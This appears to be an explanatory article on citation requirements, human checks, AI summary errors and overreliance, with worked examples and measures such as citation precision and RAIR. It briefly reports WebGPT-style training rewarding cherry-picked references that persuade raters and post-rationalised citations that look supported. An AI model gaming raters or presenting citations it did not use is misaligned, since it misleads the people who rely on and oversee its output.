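# How citation requirements and human checks affect errors in AI summaries and overreliance on them

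## What citation requirements, human checks and overreliance are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a long document or a set of search results in a few sentences. Some of those sentences are wrong, and readers often accept them without opening the source. Accepting wrong AI output is called overreliance. Two common remedies are citation requirements and human verification. A citation requirement is an instruction, training target or product rule that makes the system attach sources to its claims. In human verification, a person compares the AI's text with its sources and corrects or rejects it.

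Suppose someone asks a chatbot what research has found about AI summaries of product reviews, and gets this answer:

According to a 2025 paper from UC San Diego, shoppers who read an AI summary of a product's reviews bought the product 94% of the time, compared with 52% for shoppers who read the reviews themselves. The AI also got 60% of its facts about the products wrong.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) is a real paper and did compare summaries with reviews, but the correct number is 84%. That error is a distortion, because the source contains the fact and the summary alters it. There is also an omission, because the answer doesn't mention that the researchers deliberately picked summaries in which the AI had made a review sound more positive than it was. "Shoppers buy" is an overgeneralisation from 70 people who said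 what they would choose in an experiment. The last sentence is a false attribution, since the paper's 60% figure concerns news items, not products. The answer contains no invention, which is the remaining kind of error. A sentence about a follow-up trial by the same team in real shops would be an invention.

Omissions are hard to catch with either citation requirements or human checks. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) describes a Yale study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Every sentence in such a note may be accurate, and citations for those sentences would not show what was left out.

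### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the source text $x$ and the tokens already written, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. The probability of a whole summary $y$ is the product of those steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

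No term in this product represents whether the text is true. The source text makes wording that matches it more probable, which is why summaries tend to be mostly right. But "84%" and "94%" can fill the same place in a sentence, and the sentence is just as grammatical and confident in tone with the wrong figure. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines".

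Further training on human judgements helps only as far as the judges can spot the errors. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, false statements that look plausible at a glance. The paper distinguishes these from "imitative falsehoods", such as popular misconceptions, which a model repeats because they are common in its training text. More text of the same kind would not remove an imitative falsehood, because the model is reproducing its training text correctly.

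### Citing from memory and citing documents

A model without access to search or documents can still cite references from memory. It generates the author, title and year token by token, as it does all its text, so it may produce a fabricated reference, which is a citation to a work that does not exist.

In a grounded task the model writes from documents that a user has supplied or that the system has retrieved. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the second case: software fetches documents and feeds them to the model before it answers. In the classic version, which Nakano and colleagues summarise, a neural network turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. The better the two lists match, the likelier the system is to pick the passage:

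$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp\big(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query})\big)$$

Other systems send the question to a web search engine. Either way, a system that can cite only documents it has fetched cannot cite a work that does not exist, but it can still make an unsupported claim, one that the cited document does not back.

### Forms of citation requirement

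The simplest citation requirement is a line in the prompt, such as "give a source for every factual sentence". The model may ignore this instruction, and if it complies without being given documents, it will cite sources from memory. Developers can also train the model to cite by rewarding answers whose sources support them. They can design the product to withhold answers that have no sources, or to show a link or quotation next to each claim.

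The current type of language model that cites sources began with WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search Bing, open pages and save quotations, and their software let it write an answer only after it had saved at least one quotation. The references were mainly meant to help the people who rated answers during training. Judging an arbitrary claim takes research and expertise, but raters can more easily judge whether a quotation supports it, and they agree more often when they do. After the models were trained on about 6,000 human demonstrations and 16,000 comparisons between answers, raters preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

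DeepMind followed in March 2022 with GopherCite, a model that attached a short quotation from a document to each answer (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The software constrained the model's output so that the quotation matched the document word for word. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation fully supported it. Answers met both criteria for 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the rates among the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

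Both teams were frank about what a citation leaves open. GopherCite generates the answer first and the evidence second:

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ the retrieved documents. The model has the documents from the start, so the answer may well come from them, but Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim. A citation is post-rationalised when the model did not derive the answer from the cited source. Nakano and colleagues say that their training rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing.

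A claim can also be false even when its cited source supports it. WebGPT sometimes quoted from highly unreliable pages, and in answer to one test question it said that the power of thought can make wishes come true. It still gave truthful answers more often than plain GPT-3 did. This is weak evidence that citations help, because WebGPT gained web search and references together, and either could have caused the improvement.

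### Forms of human verification

In the most thorough arrangement, an editor checks every summary against its source before anyone else sees it. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved.

A periodic check covers only a sample of summaries. If reviewers check one summary in ten, they can directly correct at most about a tenth of the errors. The sample is more useful for estimating how often the system makes errors and for detecting whether it has got worse.

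Many organisations instead require sign-off, where a responsible person such as a doctor or an editor approves the text under their own name. This makes clear who is accountable for a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that the person reads the summary closely, and the signature doesn't show whether they did. Incentives probably affect how carefully people check. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checking AI text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

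Checks also differ in depth. A reviewer who compares a summary with its cited source can find distortions and false attributions, but has to look beyond that source to find out whether it is accurate and complete.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person says or feels about how far a system can be believed. Reliance is what the person does with its output, such as adopting its answer. Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the output was right:

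| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Finer measures, called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, also take into account what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In a randomised experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool worked faster and were about as accurate as the others when its information was reliable, but they tended to follow its mistakes.

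A person's trust in a source can also differ from their reliance on it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. On average, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in the direction of its slant. The shift was roughly 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed much of that influence. The experiment does not measure overreliance, however,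 because the product ratings had no right answer.

### When a wrong summary changes a decision

The UC San Diego paper comes closer, because the summaries it studied misrepresented the reviews. Alessa and colleagues first measured how often models change the tone of what they summarise. They had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, label each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

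They then tested the effect on 70 people, using examples chosen for their extreme changes of tone, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that participants read either an original review that was neutral or negative, or an AI summary that had wrongly turned it positive. Participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary and about 52% of the time after reading the original, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 78, p < 0.001). They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary. The paper's abstract gives the effect as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

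This is good evidence that a misleading summary can change what people choose, at least in a low-stakes hypothetical purchase, but much weaker evidence about AI summaries in general. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only about 4% of Amazon summaries shifted towards positive, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. Comparing a short summary with a full review also makes it hard to separate the effect of tone from the effects of length and style.

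The 26% figure may also partly reflect labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' own star ratings for 92% of a test set of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, then with two labels per pair, labelling errors alone could produce a mismatch in up to 16% of pairs. Three of the four models in the earlier version changed the label of Amazon reviews in 14.5% to 16% of cases, which is within that limit.

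The paper's best-known number, a 60% hallucination rate, comes from a separate test. Alessa and colleagues showed models descriptions of political news from after the models' training data ended, along with negated versions, and asked whether each was true. The models had to answer from memory. Three small models correctly judged the real items 75%, 35% and 9% of the time, an average of 39.67%. That leaves 60.33% wrong, exactly the published figure. The 60% therefore appears to be the share of true news items that the models failed to recognise as true. The model that scored 9% was right about 98% of the negated items, so it called nearly everything false. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time "when queried about the products", the same false attribution as in the chatbot's answer above.

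Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, studied AI review summaries in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. The summaries raised purchase rates, and users shifted some of their attention from detailed reviews to looking at other hotels. Customers may well have chosen better as a result, but they also read less of the material that would have exposed a bad summary.

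### Two separate questions

A remedy can reduce the number of errors in the text, and it can reduce the number of errors that readers accept. These are different effects, and one can improve while the other gets worse. If a system makes $N$ claims, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and readers accept a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{accepted errors} = N \times e \times a$$

An editor who corrects summaries before publication lowers $e$. A reader who opens the cited source and finds that it does not support the claim lowers $a$. A citation requirement could affect both, possibly in opposite directions. Nakano and colleagues raised this concern in 2021. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made its answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

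In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 1,000 claims in AI summaries are wrong and readers accept half of those, so they believe 50 falsehoods. A citation requirement then cuts the number of wrong claims to 80, but the links reassure readers, who now accept 70% of the wrong claims. Readers now believe 56 falsehoods, even though the summaries contain a fifth fewer errors.

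## How errors, citation quality and reliance are measured

Researchers count the errors in a summary by comparing it with its sources. They measure how many of those errors people accept by watching what people do with right and wrong answers.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Most methods split a summary into short statements, called atomic claims, and check each one. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news story in which Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips for a month and let it carry on. The summary says that Amazon had record sales, faced a month-long investigation and received a police order to close. It makes three mistakes: it names Amazon instead of Philips, calls the sales a record and reports an order to close. The wrong company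 name appears in several atomic claims, so a count of wrong claims includes that mistake several times.

The measured error rate also depends on how much text counts as one claim. If a sentence contains three facts and one is wrong, the error rate is 100% by sentence and 33% by fact. Language models now split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Very small claims are a problem because they lose context, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes. For example, "The drug halved the risk" may be true in a paragraph about mice but false on its own.

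Methods also differ in what they check claims against. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four methods that all split a summary into claims and verify each one, but with different evidence. One searches for each claim in the top five Google results, which tests whether the web supports the claim, not whether the summarised document does.

Finally, researchers can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of summaries that contain an error. If each of $n$ claims has the same independent chance $e$ of being wrong, then

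$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With a 5% error rate and ten claims per summary, 40% of summaries contain at least one error. Both figures describe the same system.

### Validating human annotators and AI judges

Human labels are the usual standard for these scores, but people miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers checked each suggestion and confirmed at least one error in 128 of the summaries.

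One reason may be that annotators judge a summary by its general impression. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five AI models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared those labels with the single verdict humans had given each summary. In two collections, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence labels than to the verdicts the usual definition would give, whichever model did the labeling. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

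False alarms could produce the same pattern, because one mistaken flag fails a whole summary under the strict rule but barely changes an average. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that humans had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Annotators who give one verdict per summary will probably undercount errors, so it's better to ask them about each claim.

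Checking every claim by hand is slow. Many researchers use an AI judge instead, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Raw agreement can be misleading here. Two raters who each approve 95% of claims at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives enough detail to work it out:

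| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **AI judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agree on 88.3% of answers. The judge approves 62.1% and the humans 72.0%, so chance agreement is $0.621 \times 0.720 + 0.379 \times 0.280 = 0.553$, and kappa is about 0.74, which is respectable. But in nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejects an answer the humans approve, so its estimate of the system's accuracy is about ten percentage points lower than theirs.

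Kappas of around 0.8 are common. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), an AI judge decided whether quotations supported medical claims. Its kappas with two human annotators were 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the annotators' kappa with each other, which was 0.85. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies.

A good kappa on one set of items may not carry over to another. The healthcare review describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Researchers who adjust a judge's prompt until its labels match human labels also need to test it on new items. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labelled items to tune the prompt and kept 108 others for the test.

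Some disagreements between judges and humans are about the scoring rules. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human checked 521 fields in references, such as authors and publication types, and agreed with a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement was over the publication type and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. The judge marked some close matches as false where the human called them partly right. Without those two fields, kappa was 0.84.

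The choice of judge can matter more than the difference between the systems being tested. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same AI answers in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. In a comparison of three of the judges, 60% to 80% of the citations that one judge flagged were fine according to another.

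Goo and colleagues also tested the judges on scientific claims with human labels. The strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported claims, while the most lenient caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The lenient judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims in this test, yet it flagged only about 3% of all citations in some AI answers. So researchers can't simply use a judge's error rate on one test to correct its results on another. Unsupported-citation rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same judge in the same way.

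Peisakhovsky and colleagues identified two typical mistakes by AI judges. The judges flagged details that a summary had left out, although they were instructed to check only what it contained. They also missed additions that were true but absent from the source. For example, if an article mentions a spacecraft landing on an asteroid and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, a judge that has learned this fact in training may not flag the name as missing from the article. GPT-4o caught 88% of the false additions that the researchers substituted for true ones. These were 2024 models, and current ones are probably better at the task, but a judge that has learned more facts also has more opportunities to make the second mistake.

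### Four questions about a citation

A citation can fail in four ways, so there are four questions to ask about it:

- **Existence:** is there such a source?
- **Relevance:** is it a suitable source for this question?
- **Support:** does it back the claim?
- **Use:** did the model get the claim from it?

The UC San Diego paper cited in the chatbot answer about product reviews exists and is relevant, but it does not support the claim that 94% of shoppers bought the product.

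A system can choose suitable sources but misrepresent them, or report unsuitable ones faithfully. A medical answer, for example, might cite a health agency for something the agency never said, or accurately report what a personal blog says. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models with web search. An AI judge scored how suitable the type of source was for the subject and how faithfully the answer reflected the source. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30% and 12%. In law, a real statute, correctly quoted, may still not apply to the case, so *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores existence, fidelity and applicability separately.

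A reader can answer the first three questions by finding the source and reading it. Reading the source doesn't show whether the model used it, because a post-rationalised citation can look exactly like one the model drew on. To tell them apart, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Citation recall and precision

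The two standard scores for citations measure support. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even if it is obvious. $N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that support part of a statement, but only if no single citation supports the whole statement and its citations together do. For example, if "cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" cites one source for the first half and another for the second, both citations count toward $T_{ps}$.

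Here is an invented answer with ten sentences and twelve citations:

| Sentences | Citations | Sentences supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | One each, all fully supporting | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two, each supporting half | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | One fully supporting, one irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Two, both supporting the same half | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | One, irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
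| **Total** | **12** | **7** | **8** |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two in their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 68% here.

Neither score measures omissions. Suppose sentence 8 warned that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and its citations supported only part of the warning. If the system deletes the sentence, recall rises from 70% to 78% and precision from 67% to 80%, although the answer is now more dangerous. To measure omissions, researchers need a separate list of what the summary should contain.

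The scores also don't measure whether the source is right. A chatbot that repeated Live Science's error about the 60% figure and linked to the article would get full marks for recall and precision. Liu and colleagues likewise say that they measure whether a reader can verify a statement, not whether it is true.

Other papers define precision and recall differently. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of correct citations for each question. Precision is the share of the model's citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model cited. This version of recall falls when a model leaves out an expected source. But a genuine, supportive source that isn't on the list counts as an error, and the paper's human raters marked citations to sources outside the list as "hallucinations", along with invented ones.

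### Measuring reliance

To measure how advice changes a person's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought before. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They set aside cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who keeps an answer that the AI shares may be relying on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

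$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Both would ideally be 100%. They can move in opposite directions while average accuracy improves. In an invented experiment, people answer 100 questions with two options each, and the AI is right on 80. One group sees only the AI's answers, and the other also sees links to sources:

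| Before the advice | Cases | Right in the end, no links | Right in the end, with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **71** | **78** |

The links raise accuracy from 71% to 78% and RAIR from 40% to 80%. But they lower RSR from 90% to 40%, so people become much worse at resisting wrong advice. Accuracy still improves because people have three times as many chances to gain from the AI as to be misled by it.

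A common measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of final decisions that match the AI's. In one example it rises from 73% to 90%, but the increase doesn't show how much of the extra agreement was with wrong answers.

Reliance is calibrated when people follow the AI more readily in cases where it is more likely to be right. One way to check is to compare how often they switch to right and to wrong advice:

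$$\text{RAIR} - (1 - \text{RSR}) = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1$$

Someone who switches at random scores zero. In the invented experiment, the group without links switched to right advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 10% of the time, a gap of 30 points. With links, the rates were 80% and 60%, a gap of 20. The links made people follow the AI more often but made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

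Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. All of them saw the AI's advice, and half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Without highlighting, RAIR was 30% and RSR 72%. An RSR of 72% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem mostly to have stuck with their own answers, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, participants did a little better, switching to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

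A low RSR can be reasonable. If the AI is more accurate than the person and its errors are impossible to spot, the person does best by always following it, which gives an RSR of zero. In the invented experiment, both groups would have scored higher by copying the AI, which was right 80% of the time. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance helps only if it fits what the AI can do. People often don't know what that is.

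Trust ratings can miss changes in behaviour. In the hotel experiment, highlighting changed people's behaviour, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without it and 4.40 with it. Liu and colleagues tested only four search engines, but those with less precise citations tended to get higher ratings for usefulness (r = −0.96). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that people in the 2023 experiment on consumer search found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

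### Comparing experimental designs

Schemmer and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which different people see different versions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but people vary a lot, so researchers need many participants. In a within-subjects design, each person sees every version, and researchers compare that person's results across versions. This takes fewer people, but one version can affect how they respond to the next. For example, someone who notices an AI error may stay suspicious for the rest of the session. If everyone answers first alone and then with the AI, some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time.

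RAIR and RSR require participants to answer before they see the AI's advice. Of 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this order. But most people who read an AI summary haven't first written down what they think the document says. Committing to an answer may make participants think harder or defend their first choice, so these experiments may underestimate overreliance in ordinary reading. Showing the advice immediately is more realistic. Researchers can then compare participants' accuracy with that of a group without AI, but they can't tell which individuals the AI misled.

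Researchers can plant errors or study natural ones, which the AI makes itself. They know exactly where planted errors are and can show the same ones to everyone. Natural errors are more realistic, but they are harder to find and may cluster in difficult questions, where people would struggle anyway. Blanchard and colleagues list experiments of both kinds. In one, researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies. In another, members of the public consulted models about ten medical scenarios, and the models made their own mistakes. Planted errors may also be unrealistically easy to catch. Goo and colleagues set an AI judge's threshold to catch 90% of citations to the wrong passage, but at that threshold it caught only 37% of more realistic unsupported claims.

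Experiments usually contain far more errors than real use does. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that it was right on only half of those that participants saw. At 86% accuracy, each person would have seen about two wrong answers in 16 reviews. Including more errors gives better estimates of RSR, but it makes average accuracy a poor guide to real use. If the AI in the invented experiment were right on only 40 questions, with 10 cases where it could correct the person and 30 where it could mislead them, the links would lower accuracy from 61% to 50%, the opposite of the earlier result, even with the same RAIR and RSR.

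A person's final answer also doesn't show how they reached it. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, and note that nearly every study measures reliance but few directly measure the other two. A person may reject a wrong AI answer because they opened the source and found the mistake, or because they distrust all AI answers. Only the first reason would suggest the citation helped, and researchers need records of clicks and reading to tell the two apart.

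To find out whether citations change reliance, researchers should randomly assign who sees them. Some instead group answers by how supportive readers thought the citations were, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did when they measured RAIR and RSR in 46 physicians for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Perceived support could then correlate with reliance even if the citations had no effect. Physicians who already find an answer convincing may be more likely to think its sources support it, and hard questions may also have sources that are hard to judge. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their data on this point are observational. They propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, or with no sources.

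## Why citations and checks could help or fail in theory

A citation makes a claim easier to check, but readers who see one may decide they don't need to check. Human review can also fail, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, and they accept the AI's answer when engaging isn't worth it. The paper puts this in words. For a reader deciding whether to check one claim, it amounts to checking when

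$$p \times L \times d > k$$

Here $p$ is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be wrong, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong claim, $d$ is the chance that a check catches the error, and $k$ is the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose that accepting a wrong claim would cost the reader 20 minutes later on, that a check catches 80% of errors, and that the reader expects 10% of claims to be wrong. Checking then saves 1.6 minutes on average. Without a citation it takes 2 minutes to find the source, so the reader doesn't check. A link cuts the cost to 1 minute, but it may also make the answer look more reliable:

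| | Perceived error probability | Expected benefit | Cost | Reader checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 10% | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| Citation, same belief | 10% | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Citation, more confident reader | 5% | 0.8 | 1 | No |

The reader checks only if $p$ is above $k/(L \times d)$, which is 12.5% without the citation and 6.25% with it. A more suspicious reader who expected 15% of claims to be wrong would check without the citation. If the citation lowers that reader's estimate to 5%, which is below the 6.25% threshold, the reader no longer checks.

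If a citation requirement halves the number of wrong claims in AI summaries, readers who expect half as many errors as before are right to check less. Overreliance grows when the number of errors readers expect falls by more than the actual number.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the AI's route. In small mazes, which were easy to solve, highlighting made no difference. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did not noticeably reduce overreliance, presumably because they took so much effort to follow. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. Overreliance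 also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

These results are good evidence that cost and loss matter, but they provide little evidence about $p$, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant and told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy. Every wrong route also visibly crossed a wall, whereas a wrong claim with a link beside it looks the same as a right one. A short quotation next to the claim is probably more like the highlighted route, and a link to a 60-page report more like the written directions.

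### How long to check

The inequality treats checking as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $T$ minutes is $1 - \exp(-T/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. A found error costs $R$ minutes to repair and a missed one costs $L$ minutes later. If a share $e$ of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save only one minute of later trouble:

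$$e \times \exp(-T/\kappa) \times \frac{L - R}{\kappa} = 1$$

The product of the first two terms is the share of drafts that are still wrong after the check, so that share is $\kappa/(L-R)$ whatever the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, with $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $L = 600$, it is 0.85%. If a smaller share of drafts is wrong before the check, checking isn't worthwhile.

So above that level, a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time without making the finished text more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve the text, which is the best theoretical argument for citations. But Lijo also shows that a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is lets through ten times as many errors, as long as they still check at all.

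Citations can make errors faster to find but also lead reviewers to expect fewer of them, and these two effects can cancel. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and citations halve the time it takes to find an error. If the reviewer knows the true error rate, citations reduce the share of all drafts that are wrong and still get through from 0.85% to 0.42%. If citations also lead the reviewer to believe that only 5% of drafts are wrong, the share returns to 0.85%, and the only gain is that checking takes about 6 minutes instead of 12. If the reviewer comes to believe that only 1% are wrong, the share rises to 4.2%.

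Lijo tested how false confidence affects an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of missed errors, which human readers usually have to guess.

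False confidence in an AI can also last when people stop checking its answers. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users learn how reliable an AI is only by verifying its answers, and using it without verification leaves them too optimistic. Someone who stops checking because the answers have citations will therefore rarely see evidence that would change their mind. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that, as errors become rarer, occasional checks are useful mainly for keeping people's trust accurate.

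### Trust as not monitoring, and social proof

Other accounts start from trust instead of effort. The philosopher Annette Baier's work suggests that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for instance, doesn't watch the repair. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They predict that being able to check a source makes people trust an answer more, even if they never check, and that people who do check trust the answer less.

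Ding and colleagues also draw on social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people are more likely to do something when they see others doing it. On this view, a citation suggests that someone else endorses the answer. Five citations might then reassure readers more than one, and an irrelevant link might reassure them as much as a relevant one if nobody opens it. They considered it an open question whether citation quality matters, so their experiment gave some answers random links.

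Both ideas help explain why $p$ might fall when a citation appears, but they fit less well with the cost-benefit account of why readers don't check. If trust is the absence of monitoring, an unopened link is a sign of trust. In the cost-benefit account, the reader may instead be short of time or the claim may not matter much, and higher stakes should increase checking even if trust stays the same. Low click rates are therefore weak evidence of trust. A correlation between checking and distrust is also ambiguous, since people may check because they are doubtful or become doubtful after opening a poor source.

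### How many errors periodic checks remove

A periodic check removes an error only if the summary is in the sample and the reviewer spots the mistake. If reviewers check a random share $c$ of summaries, detect a share $d$ of the errors in them and correct every error they detect, then

$$\text{error rate after checking} = e\,(1 - c \times d)$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and reviewers check 10% of the summaries and detect 60% of the errors in those they check. The 100 summaries they check contain about 5 of the 50 errors. They correct 3, which leaves 47, and the error rate falls from 5% to 4.7%. To halve the number of errors, they would have to check 83% of the summaries. Even if they checked every summary, 20 errors would remain.

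A 60% detection rate may be an overestimate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

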